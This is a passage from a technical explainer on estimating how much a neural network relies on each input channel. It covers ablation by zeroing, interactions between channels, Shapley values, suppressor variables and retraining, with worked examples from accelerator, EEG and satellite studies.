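Only $K-1$ offsets matter, because adding the same number to every logit does not change the prediction. With two classes, adjusting the offsets is the same as moving one threshold. If this removes the negative score, the intact network already had the information it needed and only its decision boundaries were wrong. If the score stays negative, the channel's values themselves caused errors on individual items.

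The confusion matrices for two classes are consistent with both possibilities. If zeroing shifted the difference between the two logits by the same amount for every item, a suitable offset would also bring the intact network to 85%, eliminating the gain. If instead the difference between the logits follows a bell curve in each class, with the same spread in both, recalls of 60% and 95% place the centres of the curves 1.90 standard deviations apart. A boundary halfway between them would give an accuracy of 82.9%. The position of the boundary would then account for 5.4 of the 7.5 points, leaving only 2.1 points, about four items out of 200, to attribute to the channel.

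Adjusting thresholds is a common step when a classifier predicts a class too rarely. *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used language models to label AI tutors' replies "Yes", "No" or "To some extent". The models assigned "To some extent" too rarely, so the researchers used a held-out fifth of the training data to set new threshold rules for the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

Most of an apparent gain in accuracy can come from one common class. The neuroscience paper *Implicit Behavioral Decoding from Next-Step Spike Forecasts at Population Scale* (2026) compared two sets of inputs for classifiers that identify which of 16 combinations of visual contrast an animal saw. The new inputs seemed to improve accuracy by about three points, but most of that came from better recognition of trials with no stimulus, which made up 26% of the data. When the researchers refitted the classifiers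 with equal weight for every class, the new inputs improved balanced accuracy by 1.9 points. The researchers kept the finding but removed it from their headline results.

With hundreds of classes and few items to fit them on, the offsets in the threshold control will adapt to chance patterns. The control also measures something different from the original score. A network already in use has fixed boundaries, so if zeroing a channel really raises its accuracy by 7.5 points, its users benefit whatever the cause. The control shows whether removing the channel is the right remedy or whether adjusting the offsets would work as well.

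### A shared cue and a cue that no longer works

Two classes can share a cue that is more common in one of them. Suppose a signal on one channel appears in most B items and some A items. A network that learns to associate it with B will make errors on those A items, and zeroing the channel will correct some of them. But it will also remove evidence needed to classify many B items correctly. In the confusion matrix, fewer A items are labelled B, more B items are labelled A, and other errors change little. The example with three classes has roughly this pattern. The A items labelled B fall from 20 to 5, the B items labelled A rise from 10 to 40, and only five C items move.

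The matrix alone can't prove that the classes share a cue, because a fixed shift towards A could produce the same counts if few C items lie near the boundary. The analyst can check whether the A items that improved contain the signal, and if they don't, the shared cue is the wrong explanation.

A channel can also be harmful if the network learned a cue from it that fails on the test data. Barberan and colleagues mention a collection of handwritten digits in which colour is correlated with the digit, so typical classifiers learn the colour instead of the shape. Suppose a channel indicates the right class in 90% of the training data and the network always follows it. Without the channel, the network uses the others and is right 75% of the time. On held-out items from the same source, zeroing the channel lowers accuracy by 15 points. On data from a new source, where the channel indicates the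 right class only 10% of the time, zeroing it raises accuracy from 10% to 75%, a score of −65 points.

A score that is positive on data like the training set and negative on new data suggests that the relation between channel and class has changed. The shift tests are still necessary, because a difference in class frequencies alone can also reverse the sign of the overall score.

Competition between tasks may also cause negative scores in networks with several outputs. *Reliability-aware multimodal sensor fusion for human motion monitoring* describes a network that recognises actions and estimates several quantities from the same sensors. Removing one type of sensor made some of the estimates more accurate. The paper attributes this to competition between the tasks, which share one internal representation. A sensor may help with one output and disturb another, so an analyst should compute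 its score for each output before deciding to remove it.

### Removing the lowest-ranked pixels

Accuracy can also rise when an analyst chooses different inputs to remove for each item. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods* (2022), Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by the gradient of the loss, with negative gradients highest and positive gradients lowest. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small increase in each pixel. When they replaced the lowest-ranked tenth of each picture with the average pixel value, accuracy on ten digits rose from 99.03% to 99.6%. Replacing a random tenth lowered it to 98.4%.

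The ranking uses the true label of each picture, because the loss measures how well the prediction matches that label. For a small change, replacing pixel $x_i$ with the value $b_i$ changes the loss by approximately

$$g_i\,(b_i - x_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient. If the gradient is positive, making the pixel darker lowers the loss and pushes the network towards the correct answer. If the replacement is the brightest possible value, the loss rises instead. Subramanian and colleagues did find that replacing pixels with the maximum value reversed the behaviour of the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels. The formula is only a rough guide for changes this large, and they themselves suggest that what matters most is whether the edges of the digit survive.

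In a more extreme test with only the digits 0 and 1, the network was still right 99.5% of the time with all but two of the 784 pixels removed. The two remaining pixels lay in the centre for a 1 and off-centre for a 0. The ranking had used the label, so the position of the remaining pixels could reveal it.

Zeroing a channel avoids most of this problem, because the analyst removes the same channel from every item without looking at the item's label. But the labels still affect the result if the analyst tries every channel, picks the one with the most negative score and reports the higher accuracy on the same test items.

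## Channels that duplicate or complete one another

The accuracy drops from zeroing single channels don't add up to the drop from zeroing those channels together. Two channels can each score zero because either one is enough to keep the network accurate. When the network's accuracy depends on having both channels, zeroing either one can reduce it as much as zeroing both.

Two small functions illustrate channels that duplicate or complete one another. For the first, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a network with one hidden unit, $h = \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and the output $1 - h$. The output equals $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$, so it rises with the sum of the inputs until it reaches 1 and then stays there. The second function is the product $x_1 x_2$. Both functions give 1 when the two inputs are 1.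 The table shows how much the output falls when zeros replace one or both inputs.

| Function | Loss without $x_1$ | Loss without $x_2$ | Sum of the two | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first function, each input can replace the other, so zeroing them one at a time misses their whole effect. Shrikumar and colleagues use this function to show that methods which change one input at a time can underestimate inputs whose contribution has reached a ceiling. In the product, the scores add up to 2, although the output can fall by only 1.

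The same is true of accuracy. The earlier classifier predicted the sign of $1.1\,x_1 + x_2$, with both channels equal to the true class. It lost no accuracy when either channel alone was zeroed, but its accuracy fell to chance when both were. In the opposite case, each channel is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, the true class is their product, and the network computes that product. Zeroing either channel or both makes the output 0 for every item, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and each channel and the pair all score 50 points.

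### Measuring the interaction

Write $v(S)$ for the network's performance when only the channels in the set $S$ are intact, and $N$ for the set of all channels. The interaction between channels 1 and 2 is

$$I_{12} = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{1\}) - v(N \setminus \{2\}) + v(N \setminus \{1,2\}),$$

which Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, call a discrete derivative. It equals the sum of the two single drops minus the joint drop. For the function with the ceiling it is $-1$ and for the product it is $+1$. A negative value means that the channels back each other up, and a positive one that the network uses them together.

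The interaction can be zero even when the channels don't work independently. If half the items in a test set behave like the function with the ceiling and half like the product, each single drop averages 0.5 and the joint drop is 1. The single drops add up to the joint drop, although the channels interact on every item.

Two channels can also appear to interact when the score is accuracy, even if their effects on the logits simply add. Suppose each channel adds 0.7 to the true class's lead over its rival, regardless of the other channel. If an item has a lead of 1.0, zeroing either channel leaves a lead of 0.3 and the network still classifies the item correctly, but zeroing both causes an error, so the channels look like backups. If the lead is 0.5, zeroing either channel is enough to cause an error, so the channels look inseparable. An analyst who wants to know how the network combines its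 channels should therefore compute the interaction for the logits as well.

### Duplicate information is not the same as a backup

Two channels can hold the same information without the network using either as a backup for the other. Suppose $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, and the network gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of 0. Zeroing $x_2$ then has no effect on accuracy, while zeroing $x_1$ removes all the accuracy the network gains from the shared information, because the network ignores the copy in $x_2$.

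A score near zero has at least two possible explanations. The network may not use the channel, or it may use the channel but have a substitute for it. Zeroing both copies, $x_1$ and $x_2$, together distinguishes these cases. The joint drop in accuracy equals the drop for $x_1$ alone if the network ignores $x_2$, but exceeds the sum of the two single drops if the channels can substitute for each other.

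Information theory describes the overlap in the data without reference to any network. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Pereira, Stroes and colleagues (2021), in *Covered Information Disentanglement*, compare the information that a feature gives about the target on its own with the information it adds when another feature is already known:

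$$I(X_1; Y) - I(X_1; Y \mid X_2).$$

When two classes are equally common and two channels each copy the class label exactly, either channel gives 1 bit about the class on its own and adds nothing once the other is known. The first amount minus the second is $+1$, and the information is redundant. When the class is the product of two random signs, one in each channel, either channel gives 0 bits on its own but adds 1 bit once the other is known. The difference is then $-1$, and the information is synergistic.

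Pereira and colleagues argue that permutation importance undervalues features whose information others "cover". Correcting this exactly would mean measuring the loss for every combination of features. Their method instead builds a statistical model of how the features and the target depend on one another, uses it to estimate how much the features' information overlaps, and learns how that overlap relates to the permutation scores. It then predicts the score each feature would have if no other feature covered its information.

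The corrected score is suitable for finding the factors behind a disease, but less so for measuring how much a network relies on a channel. The correction bases a feature's importance on the information it holds, so two identical features should get about the same corrected score even if the network uses only one of them.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Zeroing one channel measures its contribution when all the others are present. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of games in which players cooperate, averages a channel's contribution over many other situations. Imagine starting with every channel zeroed and restoring them one at a time in a random order. A channel's Shapley value is the average gain in performance at the moment it returns. For $C$ channels it is

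$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(C - |S| - 1)!}{C!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $|S|$ is the number of channels restored before channel $i$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the channels in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

Two channels can return in two orders. In $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$, the first input to return adds 1 and the second adds nothing. In $x_1 x_2$, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each input therefore averages 0.5 in both functions. (Integrated gradients, which adds up a function's slopes on the way from the baseline to the input, also gives 0.5 throughout.) The two values now add up to 1, the loss from removing both inputs. With any number of channels, the values add up to the loss from removing them all, because the gains in every order add up to the difference between having no channels and having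 all of them.

Gevaert and Saeys give an example with three players, which can be treated as input channels, and its numbers as percentage points of accuracy above guessing. The network gains 1 point with channel 1 alone, 2 points with channel 2 alone and 4 points with channel 3 alone. It gains 3 points with channels 1 and 2, 5 points with channels 1 and 3, 7 points with channels 2 and 3, and 8 points with all three.

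| Channel | Points alone | Accuracy drop when zeroed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Sum | 7 | 9 | 8 |

Channel 1 adds one point regardless of which other channels are present, so its scores are all equal. Channels 2 and 3 add an extra point when both are present. Zeroing either channel removes that point, so it counts in full toward both of their scores. Measuring each channel alone leaves the point out of both scores, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

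An exact calculation needs the network's performance for all $2^C$ sets of channels, which takes 8 passes over the test set for a colour image, 16,384 for 14 sensors and about 34 million for 25. It is impossible with 128 electrodes. The usual approximation averages over a random sample of orders, which adds noise. For 14 sensors, 200 orders take at most 2,602 passes, compared with 15 for zeroing each sensor once.

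Most of those passes also use inputs with many channels zeroed. Missingness bias grows with the fraction of the input that is missing, so it can affect a Shapley value more than it affects a single accuracy drop.

Averaging also hides how the channels interact. Both toy functions give 0.5 and 0.5, although losing one sensor would be harmless in one case and disastrous in the other. An engineer deciding whether a machine can run with a broken sensor needs the ordinary zeroing score. Measuring each channel alone, with all the others zeroed, can supplement that score and takes less computation than averaging, only $C + 1$ further passes. If a channel does well alone but zeroing it barely lowers accuracy, other channels duplicate its information. A channel works only in combination with others if it does nothing alone but zeroing it lowers accuracy a lot.

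Shapley values depend on how an absent channel is defined, which the formula leaves open. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. An absent channel can be set to a fixed baseline, as in zeroing, or given values drawn conditionally on the channels that are present, with the output averaged over many draws. Suppose a network computes $f = x_1$, $x_2$ is a perfect copy of $x_1$, both have an average of 0, and both equal 1 in the item to explain. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. With conditional replacement, each channel gets 0.5. The network never uses $x_2$, but $x_2$ receives half the credit because $x_1$ can be inferred from it.

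Pereira and colleagues mention published criticism that concludes Shapley-based scores are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance. For measuring reliance, the more practical objection is that a Shapley-based score averages several measurements that are easier to interpret separately.

### Zeroing channels in groups

Zeroing channels in groups reveals backups directly. Testing every pair takes 91 passes for 14 channels, 300 for 25 and 8,128 for 128. But testing pairs can miss a larger group of backups. In $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$ with all inputs equal to 1, zeroing any two inputs leaves the output at 1, and only zeroing all three lowers it.

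Grouping strongly correlated channels takes fewer passes. Pereira and colleagues object that the threshold for strong correlation is arbitrary and that the result no longer distinguishes the channels within a group. Synergy also doesn't show up in correlations. In the example with random signs, the two channels are uncorrelated, but the network needs both to classify anything.

When the channels are physical sensors, they can be grouped naturally by function, without a threshold. The scores for a group and for its members are most informative when reported together.

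### Fourteen sensors on a particle accelerator

*Lightweight CNN-Based Anomaly Detection for High Voltage Converter Modulators* makes this comparison for fault detectors at the Spallation Neutron Source, a research facility in Tennessee. Its accelerator runs on 15 modulators, power supplies that turn alternating current into pulses of up to 135,000 volts. In *Real electronic signal data from particle accelerator power systems*, Radaideh, Pappas and Cousineau (2022) published more than 8,600 of these pulses, recorded from 2020 to 2022. Roughly a sixth of them come just before a fault, and the detector has to recognise the warning signs in those pulses.

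Each pulse has 4,500 time steps and 14 channels, which fall into four groups:

- IGBT: the currents through six transistor switches.
- Flux: the magnetic flux in each of the three electrical phases, A-Flux, B-Flux and C-Flux.
- Power: the modulator's output voltage (Mod-V) and current (Mod-I), and the voltage (CB-V) and current (CB-I) of its capacitor bank.
- DV/DT: the rate at which the modulator voltage changes.

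The study compares four convolutional network designs. The standard one combines channels and time steps in the same operation. DS first filters each channel over time and then mixes the channels, while PW-First mixes them at each time step and then filters the mixtures. PW-First+SE adds a gate that strengthens or weakens the mixed signals for each pulse. The researchers trained every design separately on four subsystems of the accelerator, with 15 random seeds each, for a total of 240 networks. The seeds changed both the initial weights and how the pulses were split into training and test sets.

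The score is the loss of area under the precision-recall curve. All channels were standardised, so zeroing a channel replaces its values with its training average. Zeroing C-Flux, Mod-V or CB-I lowered the area by 0.16 to 0.28, four to six times as much as zeroing any other channel. The next table gives the losses for whole groups in three of the designs. The last two columns were calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in it.

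| Network | Intact area | IGBT | Flux | Power | DV/DT | Sum of the groups | Loss if all channels were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.773 | 0.267 | 0.273 | 0.346 | 0.054 | 0.940 | about 0.61 |
| DS | 0.777 | 0.254 | 0.326 | 0.222 | 0.048 | 0.850 | about 0.61 |
| PW-First | 0.802 | 0.252 | 0.233 | 0.321 | 0.036 | 0.842 | about 0.64 |

If every channel were zero, the network would receive the same input for every pulse and couldn't rank one above another. The area would equal the share of faulty pulses, which averages about 0.16 over the four subsystems. The last column gives the resulting loss, which is the intact area minus this share. In each design the group losses add up to far more than the loss in the last column, as the single losses do in the product $x_1 x_2$.

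Zeroing the six IGBT currents together lowers accuracy about as much as zeroing the flux group. A ranking of single channels would have made these currents look dispensable, because none of them is among the three leading channels.

DS and PW-First were trained on the same recordings, have almost the same number of weights, and differ only in the order of their operations. Yet the flux group matters most for DS, while the power group matters most for PW-First. The sensor information is the same for both, so the difference comes from how each network uses it.

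### Inside the flux and power groups

Comparing the groups with their members gives a more detailed picture. The sums below are again calculated from the published losses.

| Network | C-Flux alone | Whole flux group | Sum of the four power channels | Whole power group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.275 | 0.273 | 0.492 | 0.346 |
| PW-First | 0.240 | 0.233 | 0.527 | 0.321 |

In these two designs, zeroing all three flux channels lowers accuracy no more than zeroing C-Flux alone. A-Flux and B-Flux therefore seem to contribute almost nothing once C-Flux is gone. If they were backups for C-Flux, zeroing all three would lower accuracy more. In DS, by contrast, zeroing the flux group lowers accuracy by 0.326, more than zeroing any single channel.

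The differences between 0.275 and 0.273 and between 0.240 and 0.233 are too small to interpret. The DV/DT group contains only the DV/DT channel, so zeroing the group and zeroing the channel are the same operation, but the published losses for the two differ slightly. The same networks tested on the same pulses would have given the same loss both times. The group and single-channel results therefore probably come from separate training runs, and small gaps between them can be due to chance.

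Zeroing the power channels together causes a smaller loss than the sum of their individual losses, by 0.146 in the standard network and 0.206 in PW-First. If the channels were purely backups for one another, the joint loss would be larger than the sum. The networks may use these channels together, for instance by comparing the modulator's voltage with that of the capacitor bank. The gap is larger in PW-First, which can make such comparisons in its first step, but two designs are too few to establish a pattern.

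A floor effect doesn't explain the small joint loss, at least on average over the subsystems. Such an effect arises when a detector has already lost most of its ability, so that removing a second or third channel lowers its area less than removing that channel alone would have. But without the power group, the standard network still has an area of 0.427, and PW-First has 0.481. If the members' losses had added up in full, both areas would have fallen to about 0.28, which is still above the floor of 0.16.

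The flat lines themselves could also be responsible. If the modulator's voltage stays constant while its current rises and falls as usual, the input describes a physically impossible pulse, and the network may react to the mismatch. Zeroing the whole group removes the mismatch between the channels in that group.

The DV/DT channel looks like a duplicate because it can be calculated from Mod-V, and zeroing it reduces accuracy only a little. Zeroing Mod-V reduces accuracy a lot, even with DV/DT intact. Recovering a voltage from its rate of change means adding up the changes from the start of the pulse, and the filters in these networks span fewer than 50 of the 4,500 time steps. An earlier version of the paper concluded that future data collection could favour directly measured quantities over derived ones. The small loss from zeroing DV/DT supports this only for networks that also receive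 Mod-V, and finding out whether a new detector would need DV/DT requires retraining.

### The best single channel and the most important one

Mod-V separates normal from faulty pulses for a wider range of faults than C-Flux does, but most of the designs lose more accuracy when C-Flux is set to zero. For each type of fault, the researchers took the difference between a channel's average level in faulty pulses and its average level in normal ones, then divided that difference by its standard error to get a $t$ value. A larger $t$ value means a clearer separation.

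| Type of fault | Faulty pulses | C-Flux, size of $t$ | Mod-V, size of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DV/DT | 191 | 26.2 | 22.8 |
| SNS PPS | 126 | 17.0 | 16.7 |
| SCR | 131 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| IGBT | 66 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| Driver | 135 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Flux | 90 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Others | 677 | 13.7 | 11.9 |

Mod-V differs clearly for all seven types, while C-Flux hardly differs for IGBT faults. But C-Flux has the higher value for DV/DT faults, SNS PPS faults and the large mixed group, which together make up about 70% of the faulty pulses. The area under the precision-recall curve is calculated over pulses rather than fault types, so a channel that is slightly better on common faults can matter more than one that is useful for every type.

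The $t$ values also use only the average level of a pulse, while the networks receive its whole shape, so C-Flux may contain useful details that disappear in the average. A $t$ value describes a channel on its own, whereas the loss from zeroing a channel depends on how well the other 13 can replace it. The networks may have better substitutes for Mod-V than for C-Flux.

Some faults are hard to recognise from any single sensor. For Flux faults, the average level of the best single channel gives an AUC of 0.73 (0.5 is guessing). The DS network reaches 0.894, and PW-First, which mixes the channels before filtering them, reaches 0.927. Part of the networks' improvement over the single channel comes from the shape of the pulse, but the gap between the two networks comes from the order of mixing and filtering. PW-First also raises the AUC for the mixed group of faults from 0.854 to 0.894. DV/DT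 and SNS PPS faults, which are easy to detect from single channels, gain almost nothing from early mixing. This suggests that some warning signs lie in the relations between channels, although Driver and SCR faults are also hard to see on one channel and gain little from early mixing.

In one subsystem, 13 of the 22 IGBT faults are of a single kind, in which the average current through one particular switch always falls outside the range seen in normal pulses. A network could recognise all 13 from that channel alone. Zeroing that channel would still have little effect on the overall score, because the subsystem has about 700 faulty pulses.

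### Channels that only cancel noise

A channel can have a high score even if it contains no information about the class. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example. The true class $z$ is $-1$ or $+1$, and two channels record

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise unrelated to the class. The second channel contains only noise, so nobody could classify anything from it. But a network that computes $x_1 - x_2$ gets $z$ exactly. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because it suppresses the noise in another variable.

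Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the classes are equally common. The network's accuracy then depends on which channels are intact, as follows.

| Intact channels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both | 100% |
| Only $x_1$ | 69% |
| Only $x_2$ | 50% |
| Neither | 50% |

Zeroing $x_2$ lowers accuracy by 31 points, and zeroing $x_1$ lowers it by 50. The Shapley values are 15.4 points for $x_2$ and 34.6 for $x_1$, so averaging over subsets reduces the suppressor's score but doesn't bring it to zero.

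Wilming and colleagues also work out a more general case, in which both channels contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. Only $x_1$ contains the class as well. The best possible classifier predicts the sign of

$$f(x) = \alpha\left(x_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

Whenever the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best classifier gives $x_2$ a nonzero weight. Any classifier that ignored $x_2$ would make more errors, so this weight isn't a flaw in training.

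They measure importance by the increase in the mean squared difference between $f(x)$ and the true class. For $x_2$ the results are

$$\text{removal: } \alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2, \qquad \text{shuffling: } 2\,\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2.$$

Removing a channel means setting its weight to zero, which in a linear model is the same as zeroing the channel. Shuffling doubles the score because it leaves the original noise in $x_1$ and adds unrelated noise from another item. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, removing $x_2$ gives a score of 0.25 and removing $x_1$ gives 1.02. Zeroing $x_2$ lowers accuracy from 96.9% to 86.8%, even though $x_2$ is statistically independent of the class.

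The accuracy drop in this example correctly measures the network's reliance on $x_2$, but it does not show that $x_2$ is associated with the class. Wilming and colleagues regard such scores as a failure, because by their definition a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the target. This requirement is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know where in the brain a signal comes from, but wrong for an engineer who wants to know which sensors a detector needs, since a fault in $x_2$ would lower accuracy by ten points.

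One method in their comparison multiplies a linear model's weights by the covariances of the inputs. The result is each channel's covariance with the model's output, which is zero for the suppressor. For a deep network, an analyst can test whether the channel alone is associated with the class, as the accelerator study did with its $t$ values. C-Flux, Mod-V and CB-I all differ between normal and faulty pulses for most types of fault, so none of them is a pure suppressor. A channel with no such association would not necessarily be a suppressor, because each of the two random signs whose product is the class is also unassociated with the class on its own.

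Scalp electrodes are likely to include suppressors, since neighbouring electrodes share much of their noise. In the hand-movement study, zeroing C4 lowered accuracy, although this electrode lies over the hemisphere that doesn't control the right hand. C4 may contain information about the movement, or the network may use it to remove noise from C3. Zeroing C4 when C3 is already zeroed would help to distinguish these explanations. If the network uses C4 only to remove noise from C3, accuracy should not fall further. If it does, either C4 contains information about the movement or the network also uses it to remove noise from other channels.

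## Zeroing a channel versus retraining without it

Zeroing the electrode C4 shows whether the hand-movement network uses it, but not whether a new network could recognise the same movements without it. To find that out, an analyst has to remove C4 from both the training and test data and train a new network. This procedure is called a retraining ablation or, in statistics, leave-one-covariate-out (a covariate is an input variable).

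If $f$ is the network trained on all channels and $g_{-j}$ is a network of the same design trained without channel $j$, the retraining loss is

$$L_j = \text{Acc}(f) - \text{Acc}(g_{-j}),$$

where "loss" means lost accuracy, not the quantity that training minimises. The analyst needs no replacement value, because $g_{-j}$ has never had the channel. But the method is expensive. With 25 channels and five random seeds it takes 130 training runs, while zeroing needs no further training.

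### When the two results differ

In the earlier case, a network uses one channel and ignores an exact copy of it. Suppose the channels are two thermometers side by side, and 90% of the time their reading correctly identifies which of two equally common classes an item belongs to. Zeroing the thermometer the network uses lowers accuracy by 40 points, to 50%. A new network trained without that thermometer uses the other one and reaches 90% again. The retraining loss is therefore zero, even though the original network relies completely on the channel that was removed.

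The opposite result, a small accuracy drop with a large retraining loss, should be rare. With channel $j$ zeroed, the original network's predictions depend only on the other channels, so it is itself a classifier that works without channel $j$. Its accuracy can't exceed $A^*_{-j}$, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach without the channel. Therefore

$$\Delta_j \;\geq\; \text{Acc}(f) - A^*_{-j}.$$

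The accuracy drop is an upper limit on the accuracy that the analyst has to give up. If zeroing a channel costs two points, a network without that channel can come within two points of the original, because the zeroed network already does. If zeroing costs 40 points, the unavoidable loss could be anything from 40 points to none. (The inequality holds for accuracy in the long run. On a small test set, chance can reverse it, and so can a training run that goes badly.)

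The retraining loss can also be negative. In the hand-movement study, a network trained on EEG alone was about ten points more accurate than the full network with badly degraded muscle signals.

An auditor of a deployed network needs the accuracy drop, because the auditor wants to know what the network's fixed weights do. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a cue about the hospital's scanner, a retraining ablation may show that the cue is unnecessary, but this wouldn't make the deployed network safe. The accuracy drop is also the better guide to what happens when a sensor fails in service. A company deciding which electrodes to build into a new headset needs the retraining loss, because it will train a new network for the headset.

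### Eight bands, and none of them critical

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, trained a network to outline camouflaged objects in images with eight spectral bands, six of visible light (S1 to S6) and two of near-infrared (S7 and S8). They used 1,027 images for training and 500 for testing. With all eight bands, the network reached an F-measure (a relative of the F1 score, computed over pixels) of 0.805. They then retrained it eight times, leaving out a different band each time. Performance stayed high and was nearly the same whichever band was missing.

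The extra bands matter as a group. A version trained on red, green and blue alone scored only 0.707, almost 0.1 less than the version that also had the other five bands. Retraining without one channel at a time can fail to detect channels that substitute for each other, just as zeroing can. Gupta and Gupta found correlations above 0.82 among the visible bands S2 to S5, so a network retrained without one of them can easily use the others instead. The two near-infrared bands may also replace each other, which retraining without both would test.

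All eight reduced networks scored somewhat below the full one. Gupta and Gupta conclude that every band contributes something and that the complete set is "strictly optimal". The evidence is weak because they report no repeated runs. If leaving out a band made no difference and the scores varied only by chance, the full network would still have a one-in-nine chance of scoring highest.

### Nineteen electrodes and thirteen people

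Retraining produced much larger losses in *A multi-graph convolutional network method for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2025). The network distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using 19 EEG electrodes, with an AUC of 98.74%. Xu and colleagues retrained it without each electrode in turn. AUC fell by 15.27 points without Pz, an electrode at the back of the head. It fell by 12.55 points without F7, 11.21 without F8 and only 1.07 without O1. They interpret the ranking as a sign that the parietal and frontal regions are important in the disease.

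These losses are surprisingly large. Neighbouring scalp electrodes share much of their signal, so a new network should be able to replace most of what one electrode provides. Yet the loss exceeds seven points for ten of the 19 electrodes. The 19 losses add up to 134 points, although the full network's AUC is only 49 points above guessing.

Chance could explain much of this. Xu and colleagues publish one AUC per electrode, without error bars or a standard deviation over seeds. The 130 test windows came from only 13 people, and the recalls published for other versions of the network imply six people in one group and seven in the other. If a retrained network ranked all of one person's windows on the wrong side of everyone in the other group, its AUC would fall by 14 to 17 points, which is about the size of the loss for Pz.

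Training noise adds to the uncertainty. In the depression study with three forehead electrodes, retraining the same model with five seeds gave a standard deviation of 2.14 points of accuracy. The difference between one run with an electrode and one run without it would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 2.14$, or 3.0 points, even if the electrode were useless. Xu and colleagues also chose their network's layer sizes with all 19 electrodes present, which may have given the full network an advantage over the others.

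Mari, Di Vaira and colleagues (2026) give firmer results in *Multichannel Polysomnographic Sensor Fusion for Automatic Sleep Stage Classification*. They used recordings from 78 people, each of whom was in the test set once. They retrained their network separately without the two EEG channels, without the eye-movement channel (EOG) and without the chin-muscle channel (EMG).

| Missing signal | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
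|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Both EEG channels | 85.6% | 63.3% |
| EOG | 88.2% | 72.3% |
| EMG | 88.8% | 73.5% |

The full network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across the five groups of test people, and the smallest loss is 2.7 points. This suggests that the losses are real, although the standard deviation isn't the standard error of a difference. Mari and colleagues also report two sets of results for a network without its spectrogram branch, with accuracies of 88.8% and 88.9%, so training noise is probably small here. The losses in balanced accuracy are much larger than those in accuracy because about two thirds of the test windows are wakefulness, which even the reduced networks recognise well.

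### Satellite bands and the cost of retraining

Retraining sometimes takes too much computation. In *SatMAE*, Cong, Khanna and colleagues (2022) trained a large transformer on satellite images with 13 spectral bands, first to reconstruct hidden parts of the images and then to classify places into 62 categories, such as airports and zoos. They wanted to drop the bands that contributed little. They wrote that the correct test would be to repeat both stages of training without each band, but that this was "prohibitively expensive". Instead, they trained one network on all 13 bands and replaced groups of bands with their average values.

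| Bands replaced | What they record | Accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.8% | – |
| B1 | Aerosols | 45.8% | 12.0 |
| B2, B3, B4 | Blue, green, red | 17.5% | 40.3 |
| B5, B6, B7 | Red edge, between red and infrared | 13.3% | 44.6 |
| B8, B8A | Near-infrared | 16.0% | 41.8 |
| B9, B10 | Water vapour, thin cloud | 55.1% | 2.7 |
| B11, B12 | Short-wave infrared | 27.8% | 30.0 |

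Cong and colleagues dropped B9 and B10, which the inequality supports. The existing network loses only 2.7 points without these bands, so a new one need not lose more. They also dropped B1, although masking it lowered accuracy by 12 points. They reasoned that the network might have come to rely on unimportant signals in B1 during training. This is the thermometer problem, which masking alone can't settle.

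One of their other results suggests they were right. A network of the same type trained without B1, B9 and B10 reached 57.4%, only 0.4 points below the one with all 13 bands. The network with fewer bands was also larger, so the 0.4 points may not reflect the missing bands alone. But in a different version of their method, the larger size improved accuracy by only 0.2 points. If size mattered as little here, leaving out all three bands and retraining lowered accuracy by less than a point, while masking B1 alone lowered it by 12.

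Some of the drops of 40 points or more may also come from testing the network on images unlike its training data. Neighbouring bands are usually similar, so an image with ordinary red and near-infrared values but a constant red edge is unlike anything the network was trained on. The table shows that this network can't work without its red-edge bands, but a new network trained without them might get much of the same information from the other bands.

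### Equal accuracy, different reliance

Real data can behave much like the thermometer example. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, classified aircraft in satellite images into five types, such as fighters and large transport planes. They trained one kind of network on red, green and blue (RGB), another on near-infrared alone, and two more on all four bands. All four kinds reached between 91.8% and 92.5% accuracy. Training without either RGB or near-infrared therefore lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

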